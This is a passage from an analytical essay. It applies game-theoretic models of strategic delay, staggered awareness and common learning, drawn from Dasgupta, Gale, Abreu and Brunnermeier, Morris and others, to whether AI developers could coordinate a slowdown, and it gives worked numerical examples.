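Without the second chance, the cutoff would be 1 − c. The new cutoff is higher for every k between 0 and 1 − c, so in this limit the option to delay always helps. The table shows what happens at the cutoff when c is 0.3 and the one-period cutoff is therefore 70 percent.

| Cost of delay k | Share slowing early | Share joining late | Highest θ at which the slowdown holds |
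|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 59% | 73% |
| 0.35 | 54% | 25% | 79% |
| 0.60 | 67% | 8% | 75% |

A higher penalty for delay, k, pushes developers to slow early, but it also gives those who waited less reason to join late. When k is small, the first effect is much larger, because going from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the penalty. At higher values, the loss of late joiners outweighs the gain in early slowing, so the slowdown does best at an intermediate value of k, here 0.35.

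Letting developers choose their own timing works better than assigning them to a first and a second wave, because the confident ones go first and the doubtful ones can still follow. If half had to decide in period one and half in period two, the cutoff at k = 0.35 would fall to about 62 percent, which is worse than having no second period. Developers in the first wave who were not yet convinced would lose their chance to join later.

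These results change when private evidence is poor, because early movers make more mistakes and the information gained by waiting is more valuable. In Dasgupta's numerical examples, players do best with an intermediate penalty for delay when the standard deviation of their private errors is 0.1 or less, but with the smallest possible penalty when it is 0.5 or more. Evidence about AI acceleration probably falls in the noisier range.

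In Qi's (2022) model, from *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game*, a second date at which to act changes nothing if players learn nothing in between. It helps only because players see what early movers did, which brings their beliefs closer together. Qi also finds that several equilibria can return if everyone sees the same public count of early movers, instead of each seeing it with a private error.

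Late movers' information matters just as much in a draft by Chamley and Zhou (2022), *Individual delay, Learning, and Aggregate Coordination with strategic complementarities*. Their late movers learn only whether early participation passed some threshold. If waiting reduces players' payoffs only a little, the option to delay leads to less coordination than a one-period game, especially when late movers see only whether the status quo has already fallen. If waiting reduces payoffs a lot or the threshold is low, the option helps, although the equilibrium is unstable when players' private evidence is very similar. AI developers that could see only whether the race had ended would be in the worst of these cases. Public counts of developers that had delayed a model release or cut back on training would put them in a better one.

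### Waiting for information and waiting for company

Dasgupta's model leaves out a common reason for delay, which is that early movers can feel they are making a sacrifice to produce information that everyone else will use. The model has a very large number of players, and late movers learn equally well whether 10 percent or 60 percent of the others slow early, so no early mover feels this way. In a small group, that feeling can keep everyone from moving.

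Chamley and Gale (1994) study this problem on its own in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. In their model, a player's payoff does not depend on what the others do, so the others' actions matter only because they reveal what those players know.

Suppose two developers each think that AI progress may have become dangerous. A developer that slows gains 1 if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, and loses 0.6 either way. At first, each developer thinks the danger is 50 percent likely to be real. A developer's own experiments produce a warning 70 percent of the time if the danger is real and 30 percent of the time if it is not. A developer that gets a warning therefore thinks the danger is 70 percent likely, and its expected net gain from slowing immediately is 0.1.

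If the other developer were certain to slow after a warning of its own, waiting would be better than slowing immediately. A second warning would raise the probability of danger to about 84 percent, and without one the developer would not slow. If a payoff one period later is worth 90 percent as much as one now, waiting is worth about 0.13. But both developers can make this calculation, and if both wait, neither learns anything. In equilibrium, each slows immediately with a probability of about 78 percent, which makes waiting exactly as good as slowing immediately.

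Both then expect to get 0.1, the same as if they could not observe each other. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, it is a general property of the equilibrium that strategic delay uses up all the gains from learning. In the example, there is also about a 5 percent chance that two developers with warnings both wait. Each takes the other's inaction as a sign that the other had no warning, and lowers its estimate of the danger to 58 percent. That is too low to justify the 0.6 cost of slowing, so neither ever slows, although together they have enough evidence to justify slowing.

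In the working version of the paper, Gale and Chamley (1992) find that adding players does not solve the problem, because beyond a certain point extra players only add to the number who delay. A period in which few players act ends in either a surge or a collapse. Patient players almost never act when they should not, but they may fail to act when they should.

In Gale (1995), *Dynamic coordination games*, players have nothing to learn because they all know the payoffs and see every move. They delay only because acting is unprofitable until enough others have acted, and one visible move can prompt the rest to act. Suppose slowing is profitable once three of five developers have slowed. If two have already slowed, each of the other three gains by slowing, so they all do. If only one has slowed, a second developer knows that the rest will slow if it does. The first mover can reason the same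 way, and it loses money only during the short time the others take to respond.

Gale proves that as the time players take to respond to one another approaches zero, delay disappears in every equilibrium, provided the number of players stays fixed. The result is much weaker if responses are slow. When a slowdown needs three of five developers, one equilibrium has all five waiting until the third period. That delay is two weeks if they can respond to one another within a week, but six months if each needs three months to notice and decide. The delay can grow in proportion to the number of players, and with enough players there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever acts.

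The two models imply different remedies. Developers that wait because they want to know what the others know can exchange evidence directly, without anyone slowing first. Developers that already agree on the danger but fear slowing alone need more than evidence; they need fast and credible ways to see each other's actions. Gale points out that if investment were hard to observe, players would have a reason to announce it falsely, and others might then wait to see "bricks and mortar", which lengthens the response time.

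Gale's chain of responses also needs enough turns. *Coordination via delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2023) analyzes a two-period game in which no one benefits unless everyone cooperates. If early cooperation is binding, two players always reach the good outcome because the second follows the first, but three or more may not. If one of four developers slows in the first period, the other three must still coordinate with each other, and they have too little time left to do it one by one. In the experiment's four-player games with binding early cooperation, the most common strategy was to wait and cooperate only if all three others already had. If everyone in a group does this, no one ever cooperates. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause has the same form if other developers take it as a plan to go last.

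Jin and colleagues get a better result when they make the other action binding. Players can commit to the safe, uncooperative choice right away or wait. Someone who doesn't intend to cooperate might as well commit immediately, so waiting signals an intention to cooperate. In fixed groups of four, this raised the share of groups reaching the best outcome from 14 percent to over 60 percent, with a smaller gain when partners changed between rounds. For AI developers, a very large training run or a long contract for computing power might serve as a binding commitment to race. A developer that visibly held off could then signal a willingness to cooperate, even without slowing its current work.

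### The price of waiting in a two-stage game

Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, study how the price of waiting affects the number of early movers when private evidence is far from perfect. Let m be the total share of developers that slow in either stage. The payoffs are:

- m − θ for a developer that slows in the first stage
- γ(m − θ) for one that slows in the second
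- 0 for one that never slows

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower γ means waiting reduces the payoff more. The payoff rises smoothly with participation, so slowing is worthwhile whenever the total share exceeds θ. The common prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each private signal equals θ plus an error with variance σ². After the first stage, everyone sees the exact share of developers that slowed.

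In the first stage, a developer slows if its signal is at or below a cutoff x*. With infinitely many developers, the share that slows is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), which falls as θ rises, so anyone who sees the share can work out θ exactly. Park and colleagues then assume that in the second stage the remaining developers all join if θ is at most 1 and all stay out if it is higher.

A developer whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent between moving first and waiting:

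E[(1 − γ·1{θ < 1})(m(θ) − θ) | x = x*] = 0,

where 1{θ < 1} equals 1 if θ is below 1 and 0 otherwise. If θ turns out to be below 1, everyone ends up slowing, and a developer that waited has lost a fraction 1 − γ of its payoff. If θ turns out to be above 1, the early movers are stranded, and a developer that waited has avoided their loss. At the cutoff, the expected cost of waiting equals the expected loss avoided.

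Park and colleagues prove that there is only one such cutoff if the noise variance is below 2π, or about 6.3. This requirement is loose, since it allows private errors with a standard deviation up to about two and a half times that of the prior. They also prove that the cutoff falls as γ rises, so fewer players move early when they lose less by waiting.

With a noise variance of 1, a developer with a signal of 1 has a posterior for θ with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Its expected payoff from a slowdown that everyone joins, counting only the cases where θ is below 1, is about 0.600. Its expected loss from being stranded is about 0.256. It is indifferent if (1 − γ) × 0.600 = 0.256, which gives γ ≈ 0.57. For a cutoff of 0, the payoff and loss are 1.025 and 0.096, and γ is about 0.91. The table compares these cases with a one-stage game. The last column averages over the prior for θ.

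| Game | Signal cutoff for moving first | Share moving first if θ = 0.5 | Expected payoff per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage only | 1.44 | 83% | 0.92 |
| Two stages, γ = 0.57 | 1 | 69% | 1.00 |
| Two stages, γ = 0.91 | 0 | 31% | 1.04 |

More developers therefore slow early when they know that waiting will reduce their own payoff. When a late mover keeps 57 percent of the payoff instead of 91 percent, more than twice as many developers slow in the first stage. Even so, fewer slow in that stage than in the one-stage game. The second chance to slow increases early participation only if γ is below about 0.23.

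The expected payoff is nevertheless highest when developers lose little by waiting. Most developers then decide after θ is known, and all of them still join if θ is below 1. Dasgupta likewise finds that a low loss from delay is best when private evidence is poor. More generally, Park and colleagues show that the second stage raises the average payoff if γ is low enough for a given level of noise, or if the noise is low enough for a given γ. For some combinations of the two, they find that the second stage lowers the average payoff because too many developers delay.

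These gains depend partly on the assumption that late movers pick the better equilibrium. At θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.57, the assumption makes little difference. The 69 percent who move first already exceed θ, so a late mover gains by joining even if no other late mover does. At γ = 0.91, only 31 percent move first. Late movers gain if they all join, but each would lose by joining alone, so it is also an equilibrium for all of them to stay out.

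Suppose late movers are cautious and join only if early participation already exceeds θ. If we solve the first stage again under this rule, about 60 percent of developers move first at γ = 0.57 and the rest follow. At γ = 0.91, only about an eighth move first and nobody follows. With cautious late movers, a slowdown that needs half of all developers succeeds only if waiting carries a large enough penalty.

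Dasgupta's model doesn't need this assumption, because late movers see early participation with a small private error. As in the one-period game, such errors leave a single, though less favorable, outcome. With c = 0.3 and k = 0.35, the slowdown holds for θ up to 79 percent, whereas it could hold for θ up to 100 percent if late movers knew θ exactly and always chose the better equilibrium.

### What remains with five developers

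A developer cannot infer θ exactly from a handful of early movers. Suppose five developers use the cutoff of 1 from the example, and one of them waits and sees that three of the other four have slowed. That observation is about twice as likely if θ is 0.5, where a full slowdown would be worthwhile, as if θ is 1.1, where it would not be. This is useful evidence, but a developer with a pessimistic signal of its own could reasonably decide not to slow.

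Chance also plays a larger part with five developers than in an infinite population, where the share of early movers would be certain. If θ is 0.5, three of the five must slow for early movers to gain without any late joiners. The probability that at least three move first is about 83 percent with a cutoff of 1 and about 17 percent with a cutoff of 0. One company's unusual test result can therefore decide whether the others see a convincing start or a failed one.

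Park and colleagues find that in finite groups, if γ is low enough, the option to delay leads more developers to slow in the first stage than would in a one-stage game. This result assumes that an equilibrium with signal cutoffs exists for such groups, and they are still investigating whether it does. The cutoffs of 1 and 0 come from the infinite game, so they are only a rough guide to what five companies would do.

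Five developers have one advantage over an infinite number. Each is large enough that its slowing can lead others to slow, so Gale's chain of responses can work. The five may also learn more from who slowed than from how many did. If the developer with the most advanced research agents slows, its rivals may infer that it has seen something they have not.

### When everyone pays for the delay

In the models of Dasgupta and of Park and colleagues, waiting harms only the developer that waits. In an AI slowdown, much of the harm probably falls on everyone. If some developers wait six months before slowing, even those that slowed at the start have less time for safety work before the next generation of AI models.

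Suppose a late slowdown is worth γ times as much as an early one to every developer, whenever it joined. A small developer cannot change when the others join, so if θ is below 1, it gets the same payoff whether it moves first or waits. If θ is above 1, it loses money by moving first. It therefore has no reason to go first, however low γ is. If nobody goes first, nobody learns anything, and the second stage becomes a one-stage game with smaller payoffs. In the example with θ = 0.5, 83 percent of developers then slow, the same share as would have slowed at the start, but each gets only γ times as much.

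With five developers this is less extreme, since one company's early move may lead the others to slow sooner. But that company alone risks slowing while the others don't, and most of the benefit of an earlier start goes to its four rivals. Harm that delay does to all five therefore gives any single developer only a weak reason to act early, even though the group as a whole has a strong one. A government could give each developer its own reason to act early by offering an advantage, such as protection from liability, only to those that slow before a fixed date.

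Uncertainty about timing weakens the incentive further. The response window is the time left in which a slowdown still has its intended effect. If everyone knows that it closes right after the first stage, waiting is worth nothing, and developers that want to slow must do so now. If it has a 10 percent chance of closing in each period, waiting for one period reduces the expected payoff by only about a tenth, which is close to the case of γ = 0.91 where few move first. But the window has a 65 percent chance of closing within ten periods, so a developer could find it reasonable each time to wait one more period and still miss it. Early movers would also lose if the window closed before the others joined them, so this risk is only partly a penalty for waiting.

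Making it easier for early movers to wait for others also encourages early moves. In the model in *The effect of options on coordination* (Araujo and Guimaraes, 2011), the ability to postpone one's own action harms coordination, while the ability to keep waiting for others after acting helps it. When players have both abilities to the same degree, the effects cancel and players choose the risk-dominant action, as they would in a one-period game. A developer with enough money to stay slowed for a year while its rivals decide can therefore go first more easily than one that would have to give up after a month.

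## Noticing acceleration at different times

In the models of waiting by Dasgupta and by Park and colleagues, all developers get their first evidence on the same date. Real developers are more likely to notice an acceleration one after another. One laboratory might see its research agents improve sharply in January, while another sees nothing unusual until August. A developer that has just become convinced of an acceleration doesn't know whether it is among the first or the last, so it can't tell how soon the others will act.

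Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, study this problem in a stock market. Professional traders discover one by one that shares are overpriced. The price keeps rising, so each trader wants to sell just before the crash, which comes once enough of them have sold.

### From first notice to collective action

The overpricing begins on a date t₀ that nobody knows. Traders then notice it at an even rate over a period of length η, so the first notices at t₀ and the last at t₀ + η. The price collapses once a share κ of the traders has sold. This share plays the same part as θ in the earlier models, except that here everyone knows it. If each trader waits for a further time τ after noticing, the crash comes at

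t₀ + ηκ + τ.

It takes ηκ for enough traders to notice, and the last of those traders then waits for τ before selling.

For a slowdown, t₀ is the date on which AI begins to speed up its own development. Selling corresponds to slowing, and staying in the market to racing on after one's own evidence has become convincing. Suppose η is 8 months, κ is 0.75 and τ is 3 months. If the acceleration starts on 1 January, three quarters of developers have noticed it by 1 July and the last notices on 1 September. The first developers slow on 1 April, and three quarters have slowed by 1 October, nine months after the start. The race continues through the last three of those months even though enough developers know about the acceleration to stop the race, and in the last month all of them know.

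### Why informed traders wait

A trader who stays in the market for another month gains G, the amount by which the rise in the share price exceeds the return on a safe investment. If the crash comes s months after t₀, a trader who is still in the market loses L(s), which grows with s. The hazard rate h is the chance per month that the crash happens, given that it has not happened yet. Traders stay in as long as G exceeds h × L, and sell when the two are equal.

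The hazard rate depends on what a trader can infer from the market still rising. A trader who notices the overpricing knows only that it began in the last η months. After waiting for τ without a crash, the trader can narrow this down, because if more than a share κ of traders had noticed earlier, they would have sold by now and the price would have collapsed. In the example, the trader can therefore rule out having been among the last quarter to notice, so t₀ must lie within the six months before the trader noticed. If all dates in those six months are equally likely, the hazard rate is 1/(ηκ), or one in six per month.

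Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the overpricing has a constant chance λ per unit of time of beginning, which makes the earlier dates in that range slightly more likely. The condition that fixes τ is then

λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ)) = G / L(ηκ + τ).

The left side is the hazard rate, which is close to 1/(ηκ) when λ is small. The right side falls as τ rises because a later crash causes a larger loss. The two sides are therefore equal at only one value of τ.

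The wait in the example is three months if λ is very small, staying in earns 1.5 percent of the share price per month, and the loss in a crash is 1 percent of the price for each month since t₀. Nine months after t₀, the loss is 9 percent. With a one in six chance of a crash per month, the expected loss is 1.5 percent per month, which equals the gain from staying in.

If everyone knew t₀, no such wait could last, because each trader would try to sell just before the others until all sold immediately. Staggered awareness weakens this process without removing it. Suppose the crash comes after 12 months even if nobody sells. Traders who expect this sell four months after noticing. But then three quarters of them have sold after 10 months, so the crash comes at 10 months instead, and each trader prefers to sell about 3.3 months after noticing. That moves the crash to 9.3 months, the next round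 moves it to 9.1, and it settles at 9. The steps shrink because an earlier crash causes a smaller loss, which gives traders less reason to hurry.

If awareness spreads slowly enough, the traders' selling never ends the bubble. When awareness takes 12 months to spread instead of 8, traders again sell four months after noticing, but only two thirds of them have sold by month 12, when the market collapses anyway. For AI developers, the equivalent would be an accident or a government order that ends the race before enough of them have acted.

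The table shows how the delay changes with the same gains and losses.

| Time for awareness to spread (η) | Share that must act (κ) | Enough have noticed after (ηκ) | Further wait (τ) | Collective action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 75% | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 75% | 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 8 months | 50% | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 50% | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |

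Faster spread of awareness and a lower required share each shorten the delay, both because enough traders notice sooner and because each of them waits less when the others are closer behind. If τ stayed at three months, perhaps because every company's internal review takes that long, halving η would shorten the delay by three months instead of four and a half.

### Fear of being late and fear of being early

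The comparison with traders does not extend to the reason for acting. At most a share κ of traders can sell at the high price, so each fears selling too late. A developer with the payoffs of the earlier models instead fears slowing too early, because it loses c for as long as it slows without enough others. If it is still racing when the slowdown takes hold, it loses nothing and may gain from its rivals' restraint, so it lacks the fear that eventually makes traders sell. The time ηκ until enough developers have noticed still applies, but the three months for τ become an assumption about how developers behave, and the true wait could be much longer. The traders' condition would fit better if latecomers were penalized, for instance if a government placed heavier restrictions on developers still racing when the slowdown took hold.

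Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that the methods of global games do not apply to their model, because selling is not a strategic complement. If other traders sell as soon as they notice the bubble, its survival suggests that few have noticed yet, so it is safer to stay in. If the others are all waiting, its survival is no sign that few have noticed, and a trader has more reason to sell.

In *Co-operation and Timing*, Morris (1995) analyzes a game in which players' actions are strategic complements. Each of N players has a clock that started at a slightly different, unknown time, and cannot see the other players' clocks or actions. If acting means slowing down, a player who slows loses c per unit of time and gains 1 per unit of time while all N players slow.

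Suppose the players plan to slow when their own clocks reach 30 days. When a player's clock reaches 30 days, the others have all started only if that clock is the slowest, which has probability 1/N. If c is greater than 1/N, the player prefers to wait a little longer. The same reasoning applies to every player and every later starting time, so nobody ever slows. With five developers and c = 0.3, nobody slows even if their clocks differ by only a few minutes and the slowdown would benefit them for years.

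The argument also applies when only some of the developers need to slow down. If three of five must join, a developer that reaches the planned starting time has a three in five chance that at least two others have already started, so slowing is possible only if c is at most 0.6. In a large group, the limit is 1 − κ, the same as in the one-period game with precise private signals. In the nine-month example, κ is 0.75, so the limit is 0.25. If c is at most 0.25, there is an equilibrium in which developers slow as soon as they notice the acceleration, and the slowdown holds after six months. If c is higher, they never slow, however long they have known about the acceleration.

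Since people do manage to coordinate in practice, Morris concludes that players need to see and respond to each other's actions, as in Gale's chain of responses, where one visible move prompts the next. A fixed calendar date may also help. In a version closer to the AI case, where conditions change at a random time and players learn of it one by one, Morris finds that there may be equilibria in which everyone starts on a certain date, regardless of when they heard about the change. Whether these exist depends on when the change is likely to happen. A date known in advance doesn't help traders, because each would try to sell just before it. An international summit could therefore be a more useful focal date for developers than an expected announcement is for traders.

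Unexpected public events do affect traders, even if they contain no information about share prices. Abreu and Brunnermeier examine an equilibrium in which all traders who have noticed the overpricing and see such an event sell at once. In the example, if the event comes seven months after the start, seven eighths of the traders have noticed, so the crash is immediate. If it comes after five months, only five eighths have noticed, and their sales don't cause a crash. Everyone then learns that fewer than three quarters had noticed, and even traders who had sold earlier buy their shares back for a while. This resembles the quiet phase after a failed slowdown, except that the traders have learned about the starting date, not about how many of them must act.

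### Knowing that the others know

Staggered awareness also prevents common knowledge. In the example, enough developers know about the acceleration after six months. But each of them might have been the first to notice, so each must wait six months after noticing to be sure that enough others have noticed too. It would therefore take 12 months, if the race went on that long, for enough developers to know that enough of them know. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that every further level of knowledge takes another ηκ, so the overpricing never becomes common knowledge before the crash, even among the share of traders needed to cause it.

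The same difficulty arises between two parties with a reliable connection. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, call it the Halpern–Moses paradox, after the researchers who found it while studying knowledge in computer networks. Suppose developer A sends developer B an undated message that takes either one or two days to arrive. After two days, A is certain that B has read it. But B may have received it only that day and may think that A sent it one day earlier. In that case B would not expect A to be certain yet. A has to wait another day to rule this out, and each further level of knowledge takes one more day. The two developers never reach common knowledge, because both would have to reach it at the same instant. Shortening the delay to milliseconds speeds up each level but does not change the result. Dated messages and perfectly synchronized clocks would solve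 the problem.

In many situations, this failure has no practical effect. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a more permissive definition based on what each party knows at its own moment, such as A when it sends the message and B when it receives it. In their example, two generals want to attack a city together at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are favorable and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive within two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, so they do not reach common knowledge in the usual sense in time to prepare. Even so, it is an equilibrium for the first general to prepare when sending the message and the second to prepare when receiving it.

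The generals succeed because neither is worse off for preparing a little before the other, and the attack happens at a time both can recognize. In Morris's game, however, a player is worse off for every moment it acts alone. Developers could make their situation more like the generals' by agreeing to cut research on a set future date. Each could then prepare whenever it learned of the agreement, and small differences in when they prepared would no longer leave anyone slowing down alone.

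Timing also matters because companies cannot change course every day. In *Coordination, Timing and Common Knowledge*, Morris (2013) counts an event as effectively known only if a player knew it when they last had a chance to change their behavior. He argues that a lack of effective common knowledge of the time drives the results of dynamic coordination games. If a developer can change its plans only before each large training run, evidence that arrives a week after a run begins cannot affect those plans until the next run. Two developers may then have the same evidence for months without either being sure that the other has acted on it.

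### Clock games in the laboratory

*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) adapts the bubble model to small groups and tests it with human subjects. In theory, players in this game also wait for a fixed time after noticing, and wait longer when awareness spreads more slowly. The wait also depends on the size of the group. With the parameters of the main experiment, six players of whom three can get out in time should wait 23 periods, while players in a very large group with the same proportions should wait about 20.

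If players can see each other's moves, theory predicts that they wait until someone sells and then all sell at once. The first sale makes it common knowledge that selling now is better than waiting, so everyone competes for the remaining places.

The experiment involved 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in 16 sessions. Almost all sessions lasted 45 rounds. The computer assigned the students to groups of six and reshuffled the groups after every round. The price of an asset started at 1 and rose by 2 percent per period of about half a second. In each period, there was a 1 percent chance that the asset's true value would stop growing. Each subject then received a private signal at a random time within a window of 90 or 50 periods. The first three to sell got the price at which they sold, and the other three got the lower true value. In some of the sessions with the longer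 window, subjects could see each sale as it happened.

The table gives the theoretical prediction followed by the average result over the last 25 rounds, when behavior had become more stable.

| Predicted / observed, in periods | Window of 90, sales hidden | Window of 50, sales hidden | Window of 90, sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end of growth in true value to the third sale | 62 / 43 | 26 / 26 | 28 / 32 |
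| First seller's wait after the signal | 23 / 7 | 5 / 4 | 14 / 7 |
| Gap between second and third sales | 13 / 15 | 7 / 9 | 1 / 2 |

A shorter window led to shorter waits and earlier third sales, as predicted. This is the result most relevant to AI developers, because it suggests that people act sooner when they can expect others to have noticed at about the same time. The observed waits in the table understate how long subjects intended to wait, because rounds ended before the most patient subjects had sold. After correcting for this, the estimated wait was about 17 periods with the longer window and 11 with the shorter one, a smaller difference than predicted.

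When sales were visible, other subjects followed the first seller quickly, but the second sale still came about four periods after the first on average, instead of the one period that theory predicts. Brunnermeier and Morgan attribute the weaker herding to possible mistakes, because subjects sold by moving the mouse pointer over a box and sometimes did so by accident. Theory also predicts that the first sellers wait less when sales are visible, but the difference was not statistically significant.

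Subjects also reacted to how long the price had been rising, which should have made no difference. The later the true value stopped growing, the more likely they were to sell before getting any signal, and the less time they waited if they got one. In more than 10 percent of rounds with the longer window, three subjects had sold before the asset became overpriced. Brunnermeier and Morgan note that this fits a rule of thumb in which people sell once they are happy with their profit. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* offers another explanation, that people grow more anxious after the signal arrives. In its experiments, subjects waited less when they decided as the game unfolded than when they committed to a selling time in advance.

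In both sets of experiments, subjects earned more by getting out before the others, so anxiety made them act sooner. A developer that loses by slowing alone might respond to the same anxiety by racing for longer.

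## How the speed of learning decides the outcome

In the models of staggered notice, a developer finds out about the acceleration once and learns nothing more about it. Real developers keep running experiments, and eventually all of them may be nearly certain of the facts. They may still fail to act together, because each also has to judge how certain the others are. In some models, fast learning keeps a group in the outcome it started in.

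### Learning a fact and learning that others know it

Suppose two developers each get a private test result every week that bears on whether AI progress has become dangerous. If the results are informative, each developer's beliefs approach the truth. To slow down together, each must also be confident that the other is confident. *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2008) studies when this mutual confidence develops.

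Common q-belief is a weaker version of common knowledge. A fact is common q-belief if both developers assign it a probability of at least q, both assign a probability of at least q to both having that belief, and so on without end. Developers commonly learn the truth if, for every q below 1, there is a date after which the truth is common q-belief with probability at least q.

Developers always commonly learn the truth if their results are independent of each other given that truth. *Common Learning* (2006), an earlier draft by Cripps, Ely and colleagues, has a short proof. For q = 0.9, the argument starts once enough time has passed that each developer has at least a 95 percent chance of being 95 percent sure of the truth. A developer that is 95 percent sure of the danger then assigns a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90, to the danger being real and the other developer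 also being 95 percent sure of it. So whenever the danger is real and both are 95 percent sure of it, both also believe with 90 percent confidence that they are in this situation, and all the higher levels of belief follow.

Cripps and colleagues extend the theorem to developers whose test results in a given week are related, provided that each test has only finitely many possible results and that results from different weeks are independent. A developer whose results look typical of real danger then expects the other's results to look even more typical of it. Cripps and colleagues also give an example with infinitely many possible results in which common learning fails. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* gives an example in which very simple dependence between periods prevents common learning. Tests of successive versions of the same AI model are dependent in this way, so Cripps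 and colleagues' theorem is only a rough guide for AI developers.

Private messages can also prevent common learning, even when silence would have produced it. In the setting of *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010), developer B knows about the danger from the start, and developer A discovers it at a random later date. If A has a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month and the two never communicate, then after five years both are almost certain that A knows, and they have commonly learned the truth.

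Now suppose that A sends B an undated message when it discovers the danger, and that the message has a 50 percent chance of arriving each month. After a long wait without the message, B thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that A knows. A cannot tell whether B is still waiting, and even after the message arrives, the missing date causes the same problem as in the Halpern–Moses paradox, so common learning fails. If the message has only a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, B eventually attributes the silence to a slow message, and common learning survives. Dating the messages also preserves common learning, as long as the exchange is certain to end. Laboratories that share evidence privately should therefore date their reports and agree on when the exchange is over.

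Common learning makes a joint slowdown possible but does not guarantee one. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two players who repeatedly choose whether to make a risky move and see what the other did. A player who moves gains if conditions are good and the other player moves too, and loses otherwise. Never moving is an equilibrium however much they learn, but there is another in which both eventually settle on the right choice permanently. In the slowdown version of this second equilibrium, both developers race at first while they gather evidence, and then each slows if it is confident enough that the danger is real. If either fails to slow, both race for a set period, gather more evidence and try again. When the danger is real, both eventually slow down permanently.

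Angeletos and colleagues' quiet phases also follow failed attempts, but their basic game doesn't guarantee another attempt. Here both developers expect one on a known date. The drawback is the time spent racing before the first attempt and between attempts, which Basu and colleagues find harmful to impatient players.

### A fixed date or an open deadline

These results assume the danger is either real or not. If the danger instead varies on a continuous scale, as in global games, a developer can never rule out nearby values, and private learning no longer produces common belief in the usual sense. Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart (2007), in *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning*, show that this prevents coordination on a fixed date but not coordination spread over time.

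In the model, a higher θ means conditions are more favorable to a slowdown, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier sections. The slowdown fails whatever the two developers do if θ is 0 or less, holds whatever they do if θ is 1 or more, and in between holds only if both join. Suppose that joining reduces a developer's payoff by 0.7 and a slowdown that holds is worth 1. A developer then joins only if it thinks success is at least 70 percent likely.

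If both developers must slow on the same fixed date, they almost always fail to do so when θ is below 1, however much private evidence they have by then. Suppose the error in each developer's estimate of θ has a standard deviation of 0.05. To be 70 percent sure that θ is above 0, a developer needs an estimate of at least 0.026. To be 70 percent sure that the other's estimate is that high, it needs 0.063, and to be 70 percent sure that the other's estimate has reached 0.063, it needs 0.100. Each further level adds 0.037, so no estimate is high enough for all of them, and better evidence only makes the steps smaller.

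When each developer can slow at any time before a deadline and cannot reverse the decision, the slowdown almost always succeeds if θ is above 0 and there are enough rounds. This is true in every equilibrium. A developer's estimate of θ moves around as evidence arrives, so in a long enough game the developer will almost certainly be, say, 99 percent sure at some point that θ is at least as high as it really is. One such moment is enough because the developer cannot undo the decision to slow.

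Suppose payoffs shrink by 10 percent with each round of waiting. A developer then slows immediately if it gives success a probability above 97 percent. At θ = 1 the slowdown is certain to hold, so a developer that is 99 percent sure that θ ≥ 1 slows. If θ is slightly below 1, the other developer is still very likely to be 99 percent sure at some point that θ ≥ 1, and will slow then. If that likelihood is 99 percent, a developer that is 99 percent sure that θ is at least this slightly lower value gives success a probability of about 98 percent, and slows too. Repeating this step from each new value lowers the boundary to 0. Each developer only needs to expect that the other will be confident eventually, even if they are never confident at the same time.

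The process may need very many rounds, because two moments count as nearly separate chances only if a developer gathers far more evidence between them than it had before. But when private evidence is very precise from the start, both developers slow in the first round. In the published version, Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart's *Dynamic coordination with individual learning* (2012), the general condition is that players' payoffs don't fall too much when they act at different times.

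The result also depends on slowing being the choice that a developer cannot undo. Dasgupta and colleagues note that if a project succeeds only when both players invest in every round, it always fails unless conditions are good enough to guarantee success. Canceling a data center meets the requirement better, since the cancellation would still be in force if a rival followed months later. A pause that each company has to renew every month is much closer to the project that needs investment in every round.

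### Contagion through time

In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025), a player who takes the risky action gets θ plus the share of players who took it in the previous period, and a player who takes the safe action gets c. If slowing is the risky action, θ is what a developer gains by slowing alone, for example from lower liability. The model uses the previous period's share because others' restraint takes time to change the market or the research race.

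This makes developers respond to what others have already done rather than to what they will do. Koh and colleagues cite some support for that assumption. In one coordination experiment, 96 percent of choices were best responses to the current situation, without regard to the future. During a run on an Indian bank, depositors' decisions to withdraw depended partly on how many others they believed had already done so.

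Take θ = 0.7 and c = 1, with everyone racing at first. Slowing is risk-dominant, since a developer that expects half of the others to have slowed would get 1.2 from slowing and 1 from racing. If all slowed, each would get 1.7. But if everyone knows θ exactly, they race forever. Nobody slowed last period, so slowing pays 0.7 and racing pays 1. Everyone therefore races again, and the same calculation applies in the next period.

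If developers are unsure about θ, the outcome changes. Each gets a new private signal every period and sees nothing of the others' choices after the start. In period t, a developer slows if its estimate of θ is at least μₜ, with μ₁ = 1. Writing βₜ for the precision of its combined signals, as before, the later cutoffs satisfy

μₜ + Φ((μₜ − μₜ₋₁) / √(1/βₜ₋₁ + 1/βₜ)) = 1.

The first term is the developer's estimate of θ at the cutoff. The second is the share of other developers it expects to have slowed in the previous period.

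Suppose each signal has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. In period one, a developer slows only if its estimate is at least 1. In period two, a developer with an estimate of 0.916 expects that 8.4 percent of the others received signals above 1 and slowed. That makes slowing worth exactly 1, so the cutoff is 0.916. In period three, developers expect others with estimates above 0.916 to have slowed, and the cutoff falls to 0.865. It then falls to 0.829 and continues towards 0.5. It passes 0.7 after period 11, and most developers slow from period 12.

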